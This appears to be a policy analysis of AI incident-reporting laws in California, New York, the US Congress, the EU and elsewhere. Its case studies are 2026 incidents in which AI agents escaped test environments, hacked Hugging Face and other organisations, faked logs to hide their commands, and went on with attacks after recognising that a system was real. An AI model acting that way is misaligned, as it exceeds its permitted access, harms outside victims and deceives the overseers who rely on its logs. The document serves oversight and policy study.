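Arnold and Llerena object to making a basic report depend on so many contested conditions. Often nobody can tell without more information whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to greater public danger. A report is meant to produce that information, but under SB 53 the developer must have it before the duty to report arises.

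The three harm-based categories have a different weakness. If a model contributes to dozens of deaths, the government will usually know that something has gone wrong without a report from the developer.

One defence of the current trigger is that it keeps out trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. If developers had to file a separate report on every such attempt within 15 days, the report on the faked logs at OpenAI might have arrived among hundreds of trivial ones.

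They would accept a wider trigger because the reports are brief. They suggest that developers report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose safety and security failures. Deception or loss of control would require a report, but other events could too. Companies could send most reports periodically, with some information aggregated, and only the most severe events would need a rapid response. This seems workable, though each company would set its own baseline for "unexpected".

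A wider trigger would not help much if the reports still contained so little information. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a government would need to answer after the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those on public models, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. SB 53's short report need not answer any of these. OpenAI's technical report later disclosed several earlier warning signs, but the company published it voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to write detailed reporting rules and to investigate when a report leaves important questions unanswered.

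### How California arrived at this trigger

California nearly had an earlier and stricter law. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses at the end of August 2024 (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024). Eight California members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to reject it, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". He vetoed it in late September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

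Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill would have required developers to report an AI safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The reasonable-belief standard would have made it harder for developers to delay reporting until they were certain. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, which describes the breach well. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53.

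Newsom then commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put its recommendations into law. The legislature narrowed this bill too. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The committee says these changes addressed opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology and business associations opposed it or demanded further amendments.

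Asked about the veto, a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to rewrite it. Requiring developers to report more kinds of incident would take another act of the legislature.

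### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena describe the definitions of a critical safety incident in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as identical to California's, so their doubts about the Hugging Face breach apply in all three states.

The main difference is the reporting deadline. New York gives developers 72 hours, and Illinois appears to have chosen the same period. A shorter deadline means faster reports of incidents that meet the law's definition, but it doesn't require developers to report other events. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it did not require developers to report incidents in 2026 as they happened.

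### What federal law covers

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful AI models to give the federal government information about them, including the results of safety tests. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, urged Congress to write this requirement into law as an early warning system. Congress did not, so the requirement rested on the executive order alone, and President Donald Trump ended it by revoking the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

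Trump's order on advanced AI security, of 2 June 2026, is voluntary for developers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order directs agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The White House task force later declared that disclosure is not optional, but no statute on AI incidents supports that declaration.

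General laws fill part of the gap. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on material cybersecurity incidents applies only to publicly traded companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held when their models entered other organisations' systems over the summer. The rule would apply to Anthropic if its share offering goes ahead. Meta is already publicly traded, but the rule would have required it to disclose its incident only if it considered the effect on investors material.

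CNA notes that some state data breach laws require notice to regulators as well as to the people affected. Federal statutes impose similar duties in fields such as health care and finance. These laws apply to the company that suffers the breach. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's database, the victim may have to send notices while the developer has no equivalent duty. If the data contain no personal information, as the Australian government believes was the case with the Medicare portal, laws of this kind would not normally apply to anyone.

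The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could bring a case against a company that advertises its models as safe while concealing a known weakness, or one whose claims about its safeguards prove inaccurate. The Justice Department could also use existing fraud and computer-crime laws, arguing that a developer knowingly or recklessly let its system break them. Neither power sets a deadline for reporting a test that goes wrong or names an office to receive the report, though the threat of punishment after the fact may encourage honesty.

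Under SB 53, California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but breaks California law if it fails to meet them. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore in principle become enforceable, though only against developers that chose to follow it.

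### Proposals to change the law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A year earlier, it had warned Newsom in a letter against a "patchwork of state rules" and called for harmonised regulation (OpenAI, 2025). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wanted the law to cover models still in training. The request followed incidents that showed how capable OpenAI's own models were at hacking (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

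Covering models in training would close a gap, since SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power already used to train it. But this change alone would not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in July, because the obstacle was SB 53's definition of an incident. The duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model has been released, and the report form includes a specific question about internal use.

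The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, would make attempts to evade human oversight reportable. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. PolicyRisk, another legislative tracker, shows that two Democrats joined as cosponsors in August and lists no votes.

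The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models and developers the bill covers. Once a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that certain activity has occurred, it would have seven days to report it, even if no one has been hurt. The list includes a model evading oversight, resisting shutdown, or trying to deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems. It also includes theft of model weights and the appearance of certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to speed up the development of biological weapons.

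The bill's exclusion for tests is also narrow. It applies only if the behaviour arises solely because researchers designed an evaluation to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet, so a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, the seven-day deadline for reporting it would have been 12 July, by which time the attack was already under way. Agents that work this fast can do a lot in a week, although the bill would require quicker reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

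The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover some near misses. A developer would have to report if one of the listed events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or an outsider's action prevented it. It would not have to report under this provision if its own safeguards had prevented the event. That is a sensible way to limit the number of reports, though a regulator might also learn from cases where a safeguard barely worked.

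The secretary could demand records, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. These powers would address much of Arnold and Llerena's complaint that reports contain too little detail. Governments could not use the reports themselves to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would create a wider system of transparency reports and audits. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported its introduction on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, which was preparing suggestions for the bill's sponsors, describes a 72-hour reporting deadline and four kinds of event that trigger it. Three of these, unauthorised access to model weights, deception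 of the developer and loss of control, do not require harm.

The commentary's writer, who is not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as including any escape from a test environment, which would cover the Hugging Face breach. The writer wants Congress to define the term to confirm that reading. The bill would require reports almost as brief as California's, and it provides no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents.

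The FRONTIER Act would also override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. The Canary Institute's commentary warns that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties, because nothing in the bill makes the ban depend on those duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed on 19 November to keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. She had not yet published revised text.

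The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), best known for its emergency shutdown power, would also require developers to tell the Department of Homeland Security about covered incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Moran on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", a broad exclusion that some reporters mistakenly attributed to SB 53. It was introduced days after the Hugging Face breach but would probably not have required OpenAI to report that breach.

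| Law or bill | Clock | Recipient | Status | Would it cover the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state decided it did not; the faked logs make this debatable |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | State government | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same doubts as in California, and not yet in force |
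| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Commerce Department | Referred to House committee | Yes, if the models were designated |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Commerce Department | Introduced in the House | Probably, as a loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | In House committee | Probably not, because it happened during a structured test |

*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a transparency bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described separate Senate talks on a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers who have to show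 reasonable care may keep better records, but a duty of care is different from a duty to report incidents. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

Industry support has not yet led Congress to pass a law. In September OpenAI called on Congress to adopt clear incident-reporting rules before it adjourned, and to apply its frontier safety requirements only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. That week Trump had suggested that existing powers were adequate, which made it doubtful that he would sign new rules.

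Lieu still hopes to pass his bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but that it is unclear what legislation would look like and that states may move faster. New York's law, which defines a critical safety incident the same way as California's, will be in force when the new Congress meets.

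## What European law requires, and the duties elsewhere

OpenAI reported both the Hugging Face breach and its agents' posts on the German wiki to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. EU law may not have required either report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines those incidents by the harm they cause, and neither event clearly caused any of the harms it lists. A voluntary code of practice sets out most of the practical details of reporting, including the deadlines.

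### Article 55 and the meaning of a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that arises from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because it could damage public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

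Article 55(1)(c) requires the developer to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not set a deadline in days.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to a death or another listed harm. Article 55, however, concerns models. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On a strict reading, a developer does not have to report something that goes wrong with a model that has not been made into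 a system.

This mismatch matters little for agents. The Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, so the rules for both apply. OpenAI's agents could run code and reach the internet, so they would probably qualify. Theft of a model's weights is harder to fit into the definition, because copying the file does not make any AI system malfunction.

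Article 73, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), sets a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in employment or law enforcement. The company must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, not to the AI Office. It must report immediately after establishing that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

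Articles 55 and 73 use the same definition of a serious incident, and DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised it for leaving many of its terms vague or undefined. In September 2025 the European Commission drafted guidance on these terms, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), but it covers only Article 73 and expressly excludes reports under Article 55. A developer of general-purpose models can consult the draft for the Commission's general thinking but cannot rely on it.

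### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarises this commitment. Each deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
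|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer has less time to report a power grid failure than a death, presumably because an infrastructure failure can spread before officials hear about it. The developer must report either event if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. This avoids one of the problems with California's law, under which a developer may have to resolve difficult questions about what caused an event before it knows whether it must report it.

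The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer notes anything it does not yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Developers must keep their records for at least five years.

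These reports would answer many of the questions from Arnold and Llerena that California's brief reports leave open.

Signatories also agree to look for incidents beyond their own logs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources signatories must monitor. They must also give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. According to act legal, the Commission wants developers to track relevant information continuously because evidence of an incident's causes is often scattered or overwritten by the time the developer notices the incident.

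The AI Act does not mention near misses, but the Code does. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found three measures that require signatories to take near misses into account when they identify risks, reassess their safety frameworks or update their reports on a model. The reporting rules also require a final report to describe patterns that are probably connected to the serious incident, such as data on near misses.

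A near miss on its own requires no report. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal service on 5 July, the company could have satisfied the Code by recording the event and reconsidering its safeguards. The AI Office might have learned of it only from the final report on the attack that followed.

### What binds a developer

Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

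If a signatory reported a cyberattack on the tenth day instead of the fifth, the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act before fining the company. But the company, having agreed to five days, would find it hard to argue that ten was not undue delay. A company that hasn't signed can argue about what "undue" means in each case. The Commission's guidelines and published answers have less force than the Act or a signatory's promise, because they describe how the Commission reads the law, and a court could read it differently.

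On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reports under Article 55. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields match the information in Commitment 9, and developers can use it to demonstrate compliance. Act legal criticises the template for having no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three.

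The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code contains the same assurance. This gives a company's lawyers one less reason to advise against reporting in a doubtful case. The Commission can still investigate what the report describes, and the assurance does not promise a lower fine. Act legal compares the assurance with EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice for AI.

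### Whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, but that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to. The breach did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta also see no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property, so the event arguably falls outside Article 3(49).

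The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta note that these guidelines are not binding, and Article 3(49) has no separate category for cybersecurity. The Commission may mean that a breach counts only when it leads to one of the listed harms. That reading fits the text but would not settle this case. If it means that a serious breach counts even without such harm, it is adding something the legislators left out.

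One could argue that the Act alone requires a report. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied private code, which Hugging Face could call harm to its property, though whether the harm was "serious" is more doubtful. If the agents had obtained personal data, the breach might also have infringed obligations that protect privacy, a fundamental right in the EU. The definition includes indirect harm, so later misuse of the stolen material could also count. None of the published accounts establishes harm of this kind.

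The case for a report is stronger under the Code. Commitment 9, which OpenAI had agreed to follow, explicitly mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its initial report would have been due by 25 July. It told the public on 21 July. Ten days later, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic and that both companies had briefed them, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Their statement does not show when OpenAI filed a formal report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline.

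The posts on DseWiki, which harmed nobody, fit the definition even less well. Yet according to Hennis, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a serious incident report about the wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that developers had to be precise about the measures they planned.

The Commission did not say when it received the wiki report or which provision OpenAI had filed it under. Hennis recalls that Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before they discussed it publicly. If the duty to report applied and OpenAI also waited weeks to tell the Commission, that delay would be hard to reconcile with Article 55.

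Hennis suggests that OpenAI could not comfortably take a narrow view of its duty just after promising wider disclosure. This is plausible, but it depends on public attention. A company whose agents had filled an obscure wiki unnoticed would have had less reason to file a report that it wasn't clearly required to file.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Even if the Hugging Face breach was serious enough, the Act may not cover it because OpenAI's agents were in a test at the time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes those activities from the Act's scope. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from these provisions that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the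 AI Office cannot apply the Act to the summer's incidents.

A Commission official interpreted the Act differently, Punto Informatico reports in Italian. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. According to the official, this had happened with Hugging Face.

This makes practical sense, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the attacking model is for sale. But the exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, not on what the model does, and breaking out of a test does not obviously place a model on the market. The official also did not say how large an effect in Europe is necessary or who must establish it.

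The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the agents' accidental escape does not fit the Act's definition of such testing well. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which a company runs outside the laboratory to gather reliable data. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents off the internet. The Commission could still argue that the test moved into the real world once the agents were on the open internet.

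The Commission could instead focus on what OpenAI did before the escape. Article 55(1)(b), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" suggests that the duty starts before release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that a research model that is not yet on the market falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

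The answer may differ between the two models. Arnold and Llerena name one as GPT-5.6 Sol and describe only the other as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily call it a pre-market research model. It might still argue that the version tested, which had its safeguards against hacking turned off, was not the product it sold. The exclusion is a better defence for the unreleased model.

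No court has decided the question, and Punto Informatico notes that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal conflicts with the companies. If the lawyers' narrower reading prevails, the AI Office may have no right to a report about a developer's newest models until the developer releases them. California's law does cover unreleased models, but it requires reports of very few events.

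### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face breach happened three weeks before that date, when the reporting duty was in force but nobody could yet enforce it. OpenAI could argue that the Commission should not fine it for conduct in July, but that argument would be weaker for an incomplete answer in October.

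According to Mondaq, the AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent formal requests for information to two groups of companies. It asked one group, which included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, about security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other group was more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

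On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel that advises it on AI, to discuss models escaping their developers' control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. The AI Office's requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

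On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the recipients.

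Her description closely matches the August requests, so her speech alone does not show that the office had sent new ones. But Bloomberg's sources say the Commission made a separate request in October, asking both firms for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. The question about EU organisations is directly relevant to the official's theory that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market.

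Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, before any formal proceedings begin. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. A developer that ignores a request, or answers incorrectly or incompletely, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

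To fine a developer for breaking the Act, the Commission must open formal proceedings. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure. It covers how the Commission opens and closes a case, and lets the company see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The maximum fine is again 3% of turnover, so a developer with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

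The Commission had not opened proceedings against either company by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg also reported that proceedings could increase tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

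OpenAI's experience gives other developers mixed evidence about the value of reporting. It filed reports that it may not have been required to file, and the AI Office responded with further questions. But OpenAI had publicly announced the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders had exposed the wiki posts, so the office would have had reason to ask about both anyway.

### The 72-hour rule for personal data

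The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a shorter deadline, but it applies only when a breach involves personal data. Under Article 33, an organisation must notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

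This duty belongs to the data's controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. As with American breach laws, an organisation attacked by an AI agent must therefore give notice, while the agent's developer normally need not. The developer's position is less clear if the agent copies the records to the developer's servers, because the developer may then be holding personal data itself. A developer that leaks its own users' conversations must give notice itself.

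One attack could therefore require two companies to report to two authorities, with deadlines counted from different days. Hugging Face announced the July breach four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. If the breach had exposed Europeans' personal data, Hugging Face's 72-hour deadline could have passed before OpenAI's five-day period under the Code began.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

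Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's duty mainly concerns content and users. Under Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop its generation and spread, correct the problem and report to the authorities. The provider must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities.

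An agent that broke into another company's servers without a user asking it to would not fit either of these triggers well. The measures also explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer testing an unreleased model would therefore have no duty to report under them, though other cybersecurity rules might apply.

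South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Article 32 applies to operators of AI systems whose training computation exceeds a set threshold. They must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. The ministry can learn from these results whether a company has prepared for incidents, but the article sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident.

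The United Kingdom has no comparable law and relies on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily with its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A government that runs its own tests can discover some unexpected behaviour without waiting for a company's report, but it still depends on the company for access to the model and for information about the company's own tests.

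Britain has also planned stricter rules on reporting cyberattacks. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) describes rules that would require an initial notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. They would cover some attacks that are likely to have a significant impact in the UK but haven't yet, such as when an intruder gains access to a system for later use. Reporting would therefore be required earlier than under the EU's definition of a serious AI incident. But the duty would fall on operators of essential services and certain technology suppliers, so a victim in one of these groups would have to report an attack by an AI agent, while the agent's developer might not have to.

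### Other countries

Binding duties on model developers are rare outside the EU. The mapping covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Its provisions deal with risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions as well as incident reporting, and only 22% of them are in binding law. Reporting duties mostly come from older rules and apply to businesses that use AI, such as supervised firms and online platforms. A bank may have to tell its regulator that an AI system failed, even though the developer of the underlying model has no duty to that regulator.

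Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reach a similar result with a different sample. At most seven of the 24 countries they assessed (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They used public information up to the end of August 2026, so their count could miss confidential arrangements between governments and developers.

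Even the most developed laws can miss a series of small incidents. The mapping cites a 2026 comparison of California's SB 53 with the AI Act, in which Gomez and colleagues found that neither law has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. The EU's Code lets a developer cover several similar incidents in one report, but this only reduces paperwork for incidents that already qualify. It would not turn dozens of minor intrusions by the same model into a serious incident.

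European reporting rules may not spread beyond Europe, although some researchers hope they will because global companies prefer to follow one standard. According to the mapping, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare full documentation only for Europe, since the paperwork costs little compared with training the model. Other governments may therefore have to ask the EU for what it learns. Article 78(5) of the AI Act permits the Commission and member states to share confidential information with authorities in countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this route.

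## How an event becomes known to the company and to the overseer

Most reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an event, so they don't apply to events that nobody has noticed. From April 2026, Anthropic held transcripts of its models breaking into real organisations, but it didn't find them until it searched in late July. A law with a deadline that starts at discovery would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone about the break-ins during those three months.

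Before a developer reports an event to an overseer, a signal has to reach someone who suspects that something is wrong, the company has to connect the event with one of its own models, and someone has to decide that the law requires a report. Research on AI emergencies has often focused on what happens after these steps. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) places detection and verification before response but leaves both out of the framework. Gruetzemacher notes that catastrophic events may be easier to detect than less extreme ones, but the incidents of 2026 were less extreme.

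### From a signal to a report

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had entered real systems. Four of the six runs entered the same organisation's systems, so the company counts three incidents.

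The evidence in those transcripts was fairly plain. In all four runs against the same organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack anyway. In another incident, the model wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anyone reading these passages in the spring would have had good reason to stop the test. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, knew that the machines had internet access, so neither was looking for signs of it. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

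A search of old records can also miss events outside its subject. The July review covered cybersecurity evaluations. One of Anthropic's models had already filed the first of the visa applications in May, during a test that had nothing to do with hacking, which is presumably why the company did not notice until late September.

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts, but only in response to side effects of its agents' activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert of 27 June came from agents scanning the internal network. Staff investigated on 5 July after heavy agent activity had crashed an internal service. The alert of 19 July, which finally led the company to Hugging Face, came from agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have learned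 of its role in the attack from Hugging Face.

Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, which are two different failures. The staff on call on 27 June noticed a warning sign but let the test continue, and hacking during a hacking test could easily look normal. One team had seen the agents' messages to one another in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still had not grasped their significance in early July, which is closer to missing a warning sign.

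OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. The company is writing a protocol that defines which behaviours staff must escalate, who may stop a test, and who is responsible for notifying affected parties. OpenAI's published description of the protocol does not mention notifying a regulator.

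It took evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI to connect the attack with OpenAI. The agents had used accounts at four outside services, so the activity at Hugging Face did not trace directly back to OpenAI. Mondaq notes that when an autonomous system works across several organisations, it can take substantial forensic work to establish which actions were its own. Anthropic, by contrast, started from its own logs and so knew which models were responsible, but it was still trying to reach one of the three victims when it published its findings.

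A developer may also need to know which of its models was involved, since European law may treat a released model differently from an unreleased one. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the Hugging Face attack attributes about 95% of the agents to OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The logged transcripts did not show when each action happened, and about 7% contained entries that agents had faked to disguise which commands they had run. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a log is weaker evidence of what a model did if the model can alter it.

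Even after a company has worked all this out, it may be slow to tell anyone. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday. In the Medicare case OpenAI took 29 days.

### What a company should count as knowing

SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an event after "discovering" it, but the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not define that word. The 15 days could start when the company actually knows of the event, when it is reasonably certain of it, or when a diligent company would have found out.

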